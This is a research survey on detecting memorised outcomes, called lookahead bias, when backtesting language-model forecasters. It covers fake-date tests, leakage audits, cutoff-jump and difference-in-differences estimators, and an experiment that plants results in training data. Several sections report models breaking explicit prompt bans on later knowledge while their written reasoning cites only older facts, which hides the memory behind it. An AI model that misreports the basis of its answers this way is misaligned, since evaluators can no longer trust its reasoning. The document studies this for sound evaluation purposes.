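Evaluators could choose safer tests if they could predict where memory is strong. Didisheim, Fraschini and Somoza (2025), in *AI's predictable memory in financial analysis*, asked models for past share returns without any context and used the answers to estimate how much predictive power memory alone would give. They found that the bias from memory varies systematically with model size, data frequency and level of aggregation, and that it was negligible for smaller models and finer-grained data.

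Kotawala's results for the monthly return of the S&P 500 show the effect of model size. Developers rarely publish the sizes of their commercial models, but a company's cheaper models are generally smaller.

| Model | Correlation with the true return | Answers within 0.25 points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.97 | 85% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59 | 38% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 | 63% |
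| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.76 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.43 | 8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.68 | 45% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.23 | 3% |

So researchers can least trust backtests of the models they most want to test. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) found a possible consequence in simulated trading. DeepSeek 3.2 beat the benchmark by 20.7 percentage points in a 2021 period, more than any other model, and then had the largest drop, 21.8 points, in a later period. But the test covered only two periods, so a change in the market could have caused much of that drop.

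Models are more likely to remember returns for the whole market than for its parts, because people write far more about the whole. Opus 4.7 recalled the US market's monthly return almost perfectly. For five less familiar series from the same public database, such as the gap between small and large companies' returns, at most 12% of its answers came within 0.25 points of the true value. This is a problem for tests of economic forecasting, which mostly use national totals published monthly or quarterly.

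The frequency of the data alone is a less reliable guide. Llama recalled companies' daily share prices better than their quarterly investment, although the rule predicts the opposite. Its average recall strength was 0.41 for share prices and 0.03 for investment, probably because news sites report share price moves every day, while few articles mention whether a particular company's investment rose in a particular quarter.

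## Asking a model to pretend it is an earlier date

It takes less work to add an instruction to the prompt, such as "use only data before 2010", and assume that it works than to mask texts or run thousands of recall queries. Eliseev and Seleznev point out in *Fake Date Tests* (2026) that several economic forecasting papers rely on such an instruction. Sarkar and Vafa included one in their prompt to Llama-2, but it didn't prevent the early mentions of COVID-19.

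### GPT-4o told to use nothing after 2010

Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict US GDP growth for each quarter from 1990 to 2023, and told it to use no information from after 2010. They put this instruction in the system message (instructions a developer sets before a conversation), in the user message (the question itself), or in both. In the table, an answer counts as accurate if it is on the correct side of 2.5%, which growth exceeded about half the time.

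| Place of the instruction | Accuracy up to 2010 | Accuracy after 2010 | Average error after 2010 | Answers after 2010 | Refusals after 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System message only | 97.6% | 98.0% | 0.05 points | 50 | 1 |
| User message only | 98.8% | 66.7% | 0.61 points | 18 | 32 |
| Both | 97.6% | 69.2% | 0.59 points | 13 | 38 |

When the instruction was only in the system message, GPT-4o was as accurate for quarters after the pretended cutoff as for quarters before it. Nobody in 2010 could have forecast the next 13 years of growth to within 0.05 points, so the instruction failed. Accuracy was only 40% for quarters after GPT-4o's real cutoff, but that figure comes from the plain recall test and represents about two correct answers out of six.

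When the instruction was in the user message, GPT-4o refused to answer for most of the later quarters. Refusing is arguably right, since a forecaster in 2010 had little basis for predicting growth in a particular quarter of 2019, but it leaves the evaluator almost nothing to score. The few remaining answers were nearly all too high. GPT-4o may have answered without using what it had learned about later years, or it may have imitated an economist in 2010 who expected a stronger recovery. Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that it is impossible to tell which from the answers alone.

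They also tried a cutoff that moved with the question. For each trading day, they asked GPT-4o for the closing value of the S&P 500 and told it to use no knowledge from after the previous day. Its average error was 0.81%, compared with 0.61% without the instruction. For dates after the model's real training cutoff, the average error was 17.2%.

### Known answers relabelled as predictions

Qian and colleagues tested a milder instruction on their dated economic facts. For example, they told the models to assume it was 31 May 2023 and predict inflation for June. The models again labelled each answer, this time as already known or as a prediction. The table compares the answers with and without the pretended date.

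| Model | Claimed to know, no date | Claimed to know, pretended date | Correct, no date | Correct, pretended date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 1% | 76% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 4% | 43% | 44% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63% | 0% | 41% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37% | 46% | 44% | 43% |

Three of the models almost entirely stopped claiming to know the outcomes, but none became noticeably less accurate. For facts from the period covered by its training data, GPT-5 labelled 99% of its answers as predictions, and 82% of those were correct. For later facts, its accuracy was 39%.

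The prompt told the models to answer as they would have on that date, but didn't forbid them to use later knowledge. An explicit ban might have changed more answers.

### The same economy in 2005 and in 2030

Eliseev and Seleznev, economists at the Bank of Russia, found a way to test an explicit ban without having to know what an obedient model would answer. They give a model two prompts with the same economic statistics and the same ban, but different dates. One pair asks about the interest rate set by the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank:

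| Part of the prompt | Real date | Fake date |
|---|---|---|
| Use no knowledge from after | 15 May 2002 | 15 May 2002 |
| Today's date | 15 May 2005 | 15 February 2030 |
| Current interest rate | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Latest GDP growth | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Latest inflation | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Forecast the interest rate on | 15 May 2006 | 15 February 2031 |

The reasoning rests on two assumptions:

1. The model uses only the statistics in the prompt and what it learned about the world up to the cutoff in the ban.
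2. A model that does so gives the same forecasts whatever today's date is, as long as that date is well after the cutoff.

If both assumptions hold, forecasts from the two prompts should have the same distribution. If the distributions differ and the second assumption holds, the model has broken the ban. The three-year gap between the cutoff and the real date is meant to make knowledge of recent events irrelevant.

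A model's explanation of its forecast doesn't reliably show whether it ignored information from after the pretend date. In one answer to the 2005 prompt, Kimi-K2 cited only experience from the 1990s, assumed a quarter-point rise at each of the Fed's next eight meetings, and forecast a rate of 5.0%. The Fed did make those eight rises, and the rate was 5.0% on 15 May 2006. The match may have come from training data or chance, so the test needs many forecasts.

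Eliseev and Seleznev used 80 quarterly dates from May 2005 to February 2025. For each date, they collected forecasts of the interest rate, inflation and GDP growth a year ahead, 100 with the real date and 100 with the fake one. They compared each pair of distributions with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest difference, across all values, between the shares of real-date and fake-date forecasts at or below a value. For example, if 80% of the real-date forecasts but only 30% of the fake-date ones were at or below 1%, the statistic would be at least 0.5.

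A permutation test then checks whether the difference could be due to chance. The evaluator pools the 200 forecasts, randomly relabels half of them as "real date", recomputes the statistic, and repeats this 10,000 times. The p-value is roughly the share of relabellings that produce a difference at least as large as the actual one. Testing 80 dates makes it more likely that at least one p-value will be small by chance, so Eliseev and Seleznev multiplied the smallest p-value by 80.

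Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 failed the test for all three statistics, with corrected p-values of at most 0.008, the lowest that 10,000 relabellings allow. The corrected test shows only that the distributions differ on at least one date, but the forecasts differed visibly on many dates, especially around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic.

November 2008 and May 2021 show how the stated date changed the forecasts. For November 2008, the prompt gave growth of 0.8%, inflation of 3.7% and an interest rate of 1%. With the real date, the models mostly interpreted these figures as the start of a recession, while with the fake date they put more emphasis on inflation. The figures for May 2021 were similar (0.4%, 4.2% and 0%), but the models forecast higher growth with the real date than with the fake one, because they associated the real date with the recovery from the pandemic.

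### What a failed fake date test can mean

Much of the information the models used in these examples was already available on the forecast date. A forecaster in November 2008 knew about the financial crisis, and one in May 2021 knew about the pandemic. The models had been told not to use information from the previous three years and did so anyway, but an ordinary backtest would allow it. Eliseev and Seleznev read samples of the explanations for both dates and found few direct references to anything after the forecast date.

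They therefore ran another version with the pretended cutoff set to the real forecast date. This is closer to an ordinary backtest, but it can also pick up what they call context bias, the advantage a model gets from having information about conditions around the as-of date, such as the details of economic policy. Using that information is legitimate, but a model that forecasts long after its training ended won't have equally recent information, so the backtest overstates how well it will do. All three models failed this version too. Since they had already failed the version with the gap, this result can't show whether lookahead bias, context bias or both were responsible.

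The clearest case of hindsight came from Qwen3. Told that it was 15 August 2008, it based its inflation forecast for July 2009 partly on "the sharp drop in oil and commodity prices in late 2008 and early 2009". In mid-August 2008, oil had only begun to fall from its July peak.

Eliseev and Seleznev give several more reasons for caution:

- A model may obey the ban in 2005 but break it when it believes the year is 2030. The forecasts would then differ even though the backtest was clean.
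- A model may misread the prompt with the three-year gap and treat today's date as the cutoff.
- A model may pass because later knowledge affects both forecasts in the same way.
- A model may react to the date itself, which would violate the second assumption.

They checked the last possibility by moving the pretended cutoff to August 2025, close to the models' release, and varying the stated date up to 2035. The forecasts changed somewhat, but usually much less than they did between the real and fake dates. Qwen3's growth forecasts also depended on the month, but a large difference remained when the real and fake dates were in the same month.

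In another test, Jia labelled real statistics with a date five and a half years from the true one, within the historical record, instead of 2030. If a model reasons from the statistics, its pessimism should depend on whether they come from crisis or calm months. In all six models from 2026, it depended on the false date instead. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the largest effect. The difference between crisis and calm months in its share of pessimistic forecasts was 49.5 percentage points larger when Jia sorted the months by false date than by true date.

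So a pretended date can do harm, not just fail to help, because it prompts the model to recall relevant memories. As Jia acknowledges, these may be of the period rather than the outcome. But if a model's forecasts become more pessimistic whenever the prompt includes "October 2008", its forecast for that month is weak evidence of its ability to interpret economic data.

### Half of the advantage remains

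Forecasting the economy from a few numbers is an unusual task, but *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same remedy on 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus tournaments. The paper uses "simulated ignorance" to mean that a prompt tells the model to ignore what it knows, and "true ignorance" to mean that the event happened after the model's training.

They chose nine models and split the questions so that every model was in the same position. For 201 questions, the result came before the earliest training cutoff of any model, and for the other 276 it came after the latest. They told all the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. Then they computed

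gap = average Brier score on the later questions − average Brier score on the earlier questions

A positive gap means that the models did better on questions whose results they could have learned. The instruction reduced the gap by 48% overall. It reduced it by 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because elections and wars get far more coverage.

The remaining gap was larger for the three models that developers had trained to reason at length (0.086) than for the other six (0.064). Asking all the models to write out their reasoning before answering didn't help, and the gaps were then 0.097 and 0.067. Both groups kept their advantage on the earlier questions even though an automated check found that nearly all their written reasoning was free of references to later events (98.8% for the reasoning models and 98.2% for the others). The difference between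 those percentages is too small to show that memory is harder to detect in the reasoning models' writing.

Some of the reasoning clearly relied on events after the pretended cutoff. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 100% chance that a new country would join NATO in 2023, and explained that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had ratified. Both parliaments voted in March, two months after the pretended cutoff, and Finland joined in April. Other cases are less clear. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 4% chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024, citing how rarely wars end within a year. Li and colleagues suspect that it was justifying an answer it already had, but a careful forecaster without hindsight could have written the same thing.

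### Could recency explain the gap?

Part of the gap could remain even if every model followed the instruction perfectly. A forecaster whose knowledge ends in January 2023 should predict events in 2023 better than events in 2025, because the world changes less in a few months than in two years. Scores would then be worse on the later questions even without a leak.

Li and colleagues checked whether the later questions were harder for people. Metaculus forecasters scored 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones, using predictions from the first two weeks after each question opened. This difference of 0.011 is much smaller than the models' remaining gap of about 0.07. But the human forecasters could read current news, so their scores don't show how hard the questions would be for someone with no information from after January 2023.

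Comparing two models on the same questions avoids this problem. Li and colleagues used questions that settled in the last quarter of 2024, after GPT-5.1's stated cutoff of September 2024 but, by their account, before DeepSeek-V3.2's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better). On questions that settled after both cutoffs, GPT-5.1 did slightly better (0.21 against 0.23), so greater general ability doesn't explain DeepSeek's lead on the earlier questions.

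Some of that lead may still come from DeepSeek having more recent background knowledge. If its training data extend into late 2024, they contain background on the autumn's events as well as the results. Li and colleagues reply that both models answered the questions at the same distance from the settlement date, but the models were at different distances from their own training cutoffs. Their better evidence is that each model's scores got suddenly worse at its own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek, whereas ageing background knowledge should make forecasts worse gradually.

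However, the cutoffs are uncertain. Li and colleagues date DeepSeek's to December 2024 in one place and January 2025 in another, and Qian and colleagues report that its developer has not published one. On Qian and colleagues' economic facts, DeepSeek-V3.2's and GPT-5's knowledge both ended in the third quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2 may have learned about the November election without learning that month's exchange rates, but the comparison is less reliable than it first appears.

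The source of DeepSeek's lead matters less for judging whether the instruction worked. The prompt banned everything after January 2023, so a model that benefited from 2024 background news broke the ban just as much as one that remembered the results. The source does matter for estimating how much a backtest exaggerates forecasting skill, because the size of the gap alone can't show that.

Better wording may improve compliance. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, a 2025 conference paper, tested pretended cutoffs on factual, semantic and counterfactual questions and reported both potential and limitations. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) proposes two prompts based on recall, which beat direct answers and step-by-step reasoning across three models. The gains were largest on counterfactual questions, where the forbidden knowledge is related to the question only through cause and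 effect. This is encouraging for forecasting, where contamination is often indirect. But a model can learn to give answers that fit the pretended date while its memory still influences its probabilities, so an evaluator would still need to compare forecasting scores.

### Auditing the reasoning claim by claim

Li and colleagues checked only for references to later events. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) proposes a more detailed audit that also estimates how much each leaked fact influenced the forecast.

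The audit splits the model's written reasoning into individual factual claims and finds the earliest date on which the public could have known each one. It automatically passes definitions and stable facts and fails claims about the outcome of the forecast event or its consequences. For other claims, a second model checks whether the stated date is plausible and searches the web if the date is doubtful. The audit uses the latest possible day for a vague date, so "2023" counts as 31 December 2023. A claim is leaked if its date falls after the as-of date.

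The audit then gives each claim a Shapley value, a measure from game theory that divides a joint result among its contributors. The evaluator asks the model to forecast from different subsets of the claims and records how much the score changes when a particular claim is added. The claim's Shapley value is the average of these changes over all the orders in which the claims could be added.

Suppose there are two claims, A (clean) and B (leaked), and the forecast's score above the baseline is 0.2 with A alone, 0.5 with B alone and 0.6 with both. A adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes after B, so its value is 0.15. B adds 0.5 or 0.4, so its value is 0.45. The leakage rate is the leaked claims' share of the total:

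leakage rate = Σ |φᵢ| ℓᵢ / Σ |φᵢ|

where φᵢ is the Shapley value of claim i, and ℓᵢ is 1 if the claim is leaked and 0 otherwise. In the example it is 0.45 / 0.60 = 75%. With many claims there are too many subsets to try, so the audit estimates the values from a sample.

In a real case, Qwen3.5-35B was asked whether Elon Musk would be punished for a tweet about buying out Tesla, with an as-of date of 1 September 2018. Three of its seven claims described events in August, and the other four described a settlement with the US financial regulator, including Musk's $20 million fine. The model dated the settlement to late August, but a search showed that it came on 29 September. The leakage rate was 46%.

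Zhang and colleagues also use the audit to correct forecasts. Their system, TimeSPEC, searches for older evidence, removes leaked claims, lets the model try again, and makes a final forecast from the claims that remain. A simpler version has the model audit its claims without a search. The table gives average leakage rates on 1,942 questions that settled before the models' cutoffs.

| Model | Ban in the prompt only | Audit without search | TimeSPEC |
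|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 5.2% | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.7% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

On 827 questions from after all three cutoffs, the rate with only the ban was between 0.2% and 0.6%, so the audit rarely produces false positives for memory. Forecasting scores hardly changed, except that Qwen's improved by about 3 points out of 100 with TimeSPEC, which used search.

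### Clean facts chosen with hindsight

These low rates describe only what the models wrote, which isn't enough to rule out contamination. Li and colleagues' results show that a model can leave every later event out of its reasoning and still forecast better than it should.

Zhang and colleagues found similar evidence in their own stock test, which asked Qwen3.5-35B to rank five shares from the same industry by their returns over the six months from 1 December 2019, a period dominated by the pandemic. On their scale, a perfect ranking scores 1 and random rankings average 0.5. With only a ban in the prompt, Qwen averaged 0.704 over 100 rankings, with a leakage rate of 26%. TimeSPEC reduced the leakage rate to 12% and the score to 0.613, so reducing written leaks also removed some of the benefit of memory.

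They interpret 0.613 as what an honest analyst could have achieved before the pandemic. But they also argue that nobody in December 2019 could have foreseen what drove these returns, in which case an honest analyst should score close to 0.5. Some of the remaining advantage may come from real differences between the companies, and some from memory that the audit missed.

In one of the rankings, TimeSPEC correctly put the vaccine maker Moderna first and scored 0.85 with a leakage rate of 0%. Its reasoning cited Moderna's recovery during 2019, which was public at the time. But a model that has memorized Moderna's rise in 2020 can use older facts to justify ranking it first, and an audit that checks only the date of each fact will not detect this.

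TimeSPEC's last step has the same weakness. The program shows the model only the approved claims, but the model can still use what it learned in training, and the safeguard against this is another instruction to rely only on the evidence provided.

The Shapley values can't reveal this kind of memory either, because they divide up only the improvement over the forecast the model makes without any claims. If Qwen would rank Moderna first after seeing only the five companies' names, that knowledge is already in the baseline, and no claim gets credit for it. An evaluator can check for this by scoring the forecast made without claims, which the audit already collects.

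## ForecastBench scores before and after the training cutoff

Evaluators use prompts and audits to try to keep memory out of forecasts about events that a model may have read about. They can also compare these forecasts with the model's forecasts of events after its training cutoff, whose results it can't remember. If the model does much better on events from before the cutoff, evaluators often conclude that it remembered the results. Zhang and Stadie tested this check on questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark that compares AI systems with human forecasters.

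*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a live benchmark with no fixed set of questions. Every two weeks, a program draws 1,000 questions about the future from a larger bank. The bank holds market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and dataset questions, which the program generates from published series such as US economic statistics. Dataset questions ask for forecasts from a week to ten years ahead. Teams get the questions 24 hours before their forecasts are due, when nobody knows the answers.

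In 2024, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) clearly beat the best model. By mid-2026, several AI systems' scores were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters', according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute, which runs the benchmark, warns that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them.

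Each round also leaves questions with known answers, which researchers can use to backtest newer models. Zhang and Stadie collected 1,646 yes-or-no market questions that settled between July 2024 and July 2026, along with the crowd's forecast before each one settled. They left out the dataset questions, so their results don't directly cover economic series.

### Which date is the cutoff?

The check depends on knowing the model's training cutoff, but stated cutoffs are unreliable, as GPT-4o's possible knowledge of the November 2023 meeting suggested. Paleka and colleagues describe two ways later information can reach a model. After the main stage of training, developers adjust the model using people's preferences between its answers, and these preferences can reveal a little news. The system message can also contain some. The one in Anthropic's Claude app reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's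 inauguration in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

Some developers publish two cutoff dates for a model. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on data up to July 2025 but describes its knowledge as most extensive and reliable up to January 2025. A question that settled in April 2025 falls after the January date, but its answer may be in the training data, so an evaluator who wants clean questions has to use the later date.

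Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, measured when models' knowledge ends. They asked each model 1,713 questions about news events since 2021, scored the answers from 0 to 2, and used an algorithm to find dates when the average score dropped.

| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 |
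| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 |

Asking the models was even less reliable. Grok-4 gave its own cutoff as November 2023, and GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021.

Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and to 0.05 in December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have added selected newer data to an older base. Refusals complicate the measurement because Claude declined 95% of the questions after December 2024, perhaps including some about events it had read about. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) allows for a gradual end to a model's knowledge. It plots monthly accuracy on 9,000 questions about financial facts and estimates both when accuracy starts to fall and when it reaches its lower level.

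The release date is a safer limit, since a model can't have learned about events that happened after its developer finished it. This is certain for open models, whose parameters anyone can download and keep. Pęzik and colleagues consider it less reliable for models that run only on a company's servers, but Paleka and colleagues point out that most developers release a changed model under a new version name. The evaluator still has to turn off web search and check the system message. Cutoffs have moved closer to release dates, so using the release date now excludes fewer questions than it used to.

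### Four models that failed the check

Zhang and Stadie tried the before-and-after check on questions where it should find nothing. For each of five leading models, they kept only questions that settled at least 30 days after its stated cutoff, which left between 332 and 767. They scored each forecast by its improvement on the crowd's Brier score:

s = (c − y)² − (p − y)²

where c is the crowd's forecast, p is the model's forecast and y is the result. Here a higher score is better, and a positive one means that the model beat the crowd. They then split each model's questions at the median settlement date and compared the two halves.

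GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GPT-5.5 did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061 points. An evaluator who mistook the dividing date for the cutoff would have concluded that all four had memorized results. Only MiniMax-M3's gap, 0.017, was not significant. It had the latest cutoff, January 2026, and so the shortest period of clean questions. When Zhang and Stadie gave all five models only questions from that period, March to July 2026, none of the gaps was significant. GPT-5.5's gap fell from 0.061 to 0.008. So the size of the gap depended on the length of the period the questions covered.

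A likely explanation is that the model lacks recent news. GPT-5.5 has a stated cutoff of December 2025, so for a question that settles in July 2026, it lacks seven months of news that the crowd has read. Its score relative to the crowd therefore gets worse over time, even if it has memorized no results. Memorized results would produce the same pattern in a comparison of scores before and after the cutoff.

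The shrinking gaps don't show that the stated cutoffs are accurate, although Zhang and Stadie also take them as evidence of this. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so its training data could not include results from March 2026, whether that data ended in September 2024, as stated, or several months later. If it did end later, the contaminated questions would be from late 2024 and early 2025, which the shorter period leaves out. Repeating the test with only questions that settled after each model's release would rule out this contamination.

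### More questions don't separate memory from recency

Lopez-Lira and colleagues had argued that a model's answers can't reveal how it would have forecast without having seen the results. Zhang and Stadie prove a related theorem about average scores, with recency included. Before the cutoff,

measured Brier score = honest Brier score − gain from memory

where the honest score is the one that the model would get from legitimate information alone. The evaluator observes only the measured score. After the cutoff, the gain from memory is zero and the two scores are equal, but the honest score may have been different earlier, because the model's background knowledge was fresher or the questions were harder.

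Suppose a model's average Brier score is 0.15 before its cutoff and 0.20 after it, where lower is better. If it would have scored 0.20 on the earlier questions without remembering any answers, memory improved that score by 0.05. If recency explains the whole difference, memory contributed nothing. If the earlier questions were harder and the model would have scored 0.23 on them without memory, memory contributed 0.08. In principle, the score without memory could be anything from 0.15 to 1, the worst possible Brier score, so the gain from memory could be anything from 0 to 0.85. More questions would make the estimate of 0.15 more precise but wouldn't narrow this range. Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't prove that a backtest is clean either, because memory could have offset harder questions before the cutoff.

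The range is so wide because the theorem allows for an honest model that forecasts extremely badly. If an evaluator assumes that the honest model would have done at least as well as someone who always answers 50%, the upper limit falls to 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10. The range is still too wide for most purposes, since a gain of 0.10 would be a large part of any forecaster's score.

### Half the pull gives three quarters of the gain

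To work out where memory inflates scores most, Zhang and Stadie assume that it pulls a forecast part of the way towards the result. If h is the honest forecast and w is the strength of the pull, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), the model answers

p = (1 − w)h + wy

Subtracting y from both sides gives p − y = (1 − w)(h − y). The pull shrinks the error by the factor 1 − w, and the Brier score squares the error. With b = (h − y)² for the honest Brier score, the measured score is therefore (1 − w)²b, and the gain is

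b − (1 − w)²b = b(2w − w²)

For the question about a US recession in 2023, where y = 0, an honest forecast of 65% gives b = 0.4225.

| Pull w | Forecast | Brier score | Gain | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 0.4225 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 45.5% | 0.2070 | 0.2155 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 32.5% | 0.1056 | 0.3169 | 75% |
| 1 | 0% | 0 | 0.4225 | 100% |

Moving a forecast halfway to the true outcome removes 75% of its squared error, because squared error falls fastest at first. A model can therefore get most of the benefit of remembering the outcome while still giving a moderate probability that looks like a forecast made without that memory.

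The gain also depends on b. If the honest forecast had been 10% instead of 65%, b would be 0.01 and half the pull would gain only 0.0075. Ten such leaked questions in a test of 100 would improve the average score by less than 0.001, compared with 0.032 for ten surprises like the recession question. The percentage of questions a model has seen is therefore a poor guide to how much its score is inflated.

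The formula assumes that memory always helps, but memory may have misled GPT-3.5 about the Pfizer headline. The formula also depends on the Brier score. On a coding test that a model passes or fails, the gain is proportional to the pull.

### Looking for a jump at the cutoff

Scores alone aren't enough, so an evaluator needs an outside reference, such as the date of the training cutoff. Statisticians call this method regression discontinuity. It uses the fact that a model's background knowledge goes out of date gradually, while its memory of results should end at the cutoff.

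1. Choose questions that settled shortly before or after the cutoff, for example within 90 days.
2. Estimate the model's average Brier score on each side, as close to the cutoff as the data allow.
3. Subtract the score just before the cutoff from the score just after it.

If the score is 0.15 just before the cutoff and 0.19 just after, the jump is 0.04. The method's main assumption is that the score would have changed smoothly through the cutoff if the model had no memory of the outcomes. Under that assumption, memory improved the score by 0.04 at the cutoff.

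The assumption fails if the mix of questions changes at the same time, for example because a site releases a batch of unusually hard questions that week. The evaluator can check for this by looking for jumps in scores at other dates, where there should be none. Comparing the model with the crowd also helps, because harder questions tend to make both less accurate.

Other problems make the jump too small. Events from the last weeks before the cutoff have had little time to appear in training data, so the model may have memorized little about them. Some results, such as that of an election with decisive polls, are practically certain before they are official, so a model can forecast them well even though they settle after its cutoff. If a developer adds newer data in stages, there may be no single date at which to look for a jump.

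The jump also measures memory only at the cutoff. To correct the score of a whole backtest, the evaluator has to fit a curve to the clean scores and extend it back past the cutoff. When Zhang and Stadie tried this with GPT-4o on programming problems, the correction ranged from −0.105 to +0.172 depending on the curve and the period, so they didn't use the correction.

### Comparing with a model that hasn't seen the results

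Difference in differences uses a second model, the control, whose training ended before any of the test questions settled. Its change over time shows the effect of recency and question difficulty, and the evaluator subtracts that change from the tested model's. In this invented example, lower Brier scores are better:

| Model | Before the tested model's cutoff | After it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
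| Tested model | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Control | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

The changes differ by 0.04, which is the estimated gain from memory. Adding this back to the measured score of 0.13 gives an adjusted score of 0.17.

The control can be a better or worse forecaster overall, since a constant difference cancels out. But its score has to change by the same amount as the tested model's would without any memory of the results, and this is hard to guarantee. A control that has seen none of the results must have an earlier cutoff, so its knowledge is out of date when the test period begins. A weak control may barely benefit from recent knowledge, so its score changes too little and the method attributes the tested model's benefit from recent knowledge to memory. If the control's score falls too quickly, the method underestimates the effect of memory or misses it.

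The evaluator can compare the two models' score trends in a later period, when neither could have seen the results. If the gap between their scores changes steadily then, it may also have changed before the cutoff. This test can reveal a bad control, but it can't prove that a control was good in the earlier period, which is the one that matters.

Zhang and Stadie also tried rewording each question several times and averaging the forecasts. If memory has moved a forecast only part of the way toward the actual result, the remaining error should be in the same direction as that move. But this signal disappears when a model has memorised the result completely, and ordinary overconfidence can reverse it. On real forecasts, a positive result depended on how they corrected for overconfidence, so they use this method only to detect memory, not to measure it.

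### Planting the answers

To test the estimators, Zhang and Stadie needed models with known contamination. They began with published results from Hubble, a set of models that other researchers had trained from scratch in pairs. Both models in a pair had the same training, except that one model's data also included questions and answers from four ordinary benchmarks, repeated up to 256 times. In the 8-billion-parameter pair, contamination raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point on questions that appeared once in the training data, 21 points on those that appeared 16 times and 40 points on those that appeared 256 times.

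Hubble can't show whether the estimators separate memory from recency, because its questions are not forecasts and have no dates. Zhang and Stadie therefore continued training two copies of the base version of Qwen3.5-35B. Both copies saw the same Wikipedia text, about 95 million tokens, mixed with machine-written news articles and similar documents on 988 ForecastBench questions. These questions had all settled before April 2026, the date they treated as the training cutoff. One copy's documents stated the results, while the other's covered the same topics with the results removed, to give it background knowledge without the answers. They randomly assigned each question's documents to appear 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 times.

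The contaminated copy did no better than its clean twin on questions without any documents. On questions whose documents it had seen, its Brier score was better by about 0.01 after one exposure, about 0.04 after 16, and 0.063 after 64. The jump method gave a rise of 0.052 for the contaminated copy at the pretended cutoff, compared with 0.012 for the clean twin and −0.014 for the contaminated copy at a false date 120 days earlier. So recency alone did not produce a large jump.

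But the jump of 0.052 was about twice the true average gain of 0.024. Of the planted results, 83% were "no", and the contaminated copy learned to answer "no" more often in general. This did little harm to its forecasts before the pretended cutoff, where few questions settled as "yes", but made them worse after the cutoff, where 36% of questions settled as "yes". The jump therefore combined better scores before the cutoff with worse scores after it. Contamination in real training data is less one-sided, and this effect is probably smaller there. Even so, a jump measures the total effect of contamination at the cutoff, not how much the model remembers.

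The evidence for the formula is mixed. When Zhang and Stadie sorted questions by the clean twin's error, the gain after 64 exposures rose from 0.010 in the easiest fifth to 0.128 in the hardest. This roughly matched the formula, although the gain in the hardest fifth was smaller than predicted. Sorting this way partly selects questions on which the clean twin was unlucky. When they sorted by how uncertain the crowd had been beforehand, the gains in the three groups were 0.068, 0.068 and 0.053, while the formula predicted 0.127 for the most uncertain group. They conclude that the pull gets weaker on harder questions. The second result gives little reason to think that an evaluator can tell in advance which questions' scores memory will inflate most.

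### Current models: mostly nulls

Zhang and Stadie then applied both methods to commercial and open models. To measure the jump at a model's own cutoff, they subtracted the scores of MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7. Both models have cutoffs in January 2026 and may have memorized many of the results, but they should show no jump at the earlier dates tested. For difference in differences, they used GPT-5 as the control and July 2025 as the dividing date. In the table, a positive estimate means inflation, and the detection limit is the smallest effect that the test would detect about 80% of the time.

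| Method | Model | Estimate | 95% interval | Detection limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | DeepSeek-V3.1 | −0.009 | −0.055 to 0.055 | 0.077 |
| Jump | Kimi-K2.6 | 0.022 | −0.092 to 0.066 | 0.111 |
| Jump | GPT-5.4 | −0.051 | −0.130 to 0.007 | 0.098 |
| Jump | GPT-5.5 | 0.034 | −0.007 to 0.070 | 0.053 |
| Difference in differences | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.020 | −0.063 to 0.074 | 0.098 |
| Difference in differences | Kimi-K2.6 | −0.016 | −0.058 to 0.010 | 0.047 |
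| Difference in differences | DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.034 | −0.088 to 0.000 | 0.062 |
| Difference in differences | GLM-4.7 | −0.031 | −0.076 to −0.002 | 0.052 |
| Difference in differences | MiniMax-M3 | 0.000 | −0.039 to 0.026 | 0.046 |

None of the nine estimates is significantly positive, but the detection limits are high. In the planted experiment, 16 exposures to documents that stated the result improved scores by about 0.04, which is below every limit in the table.

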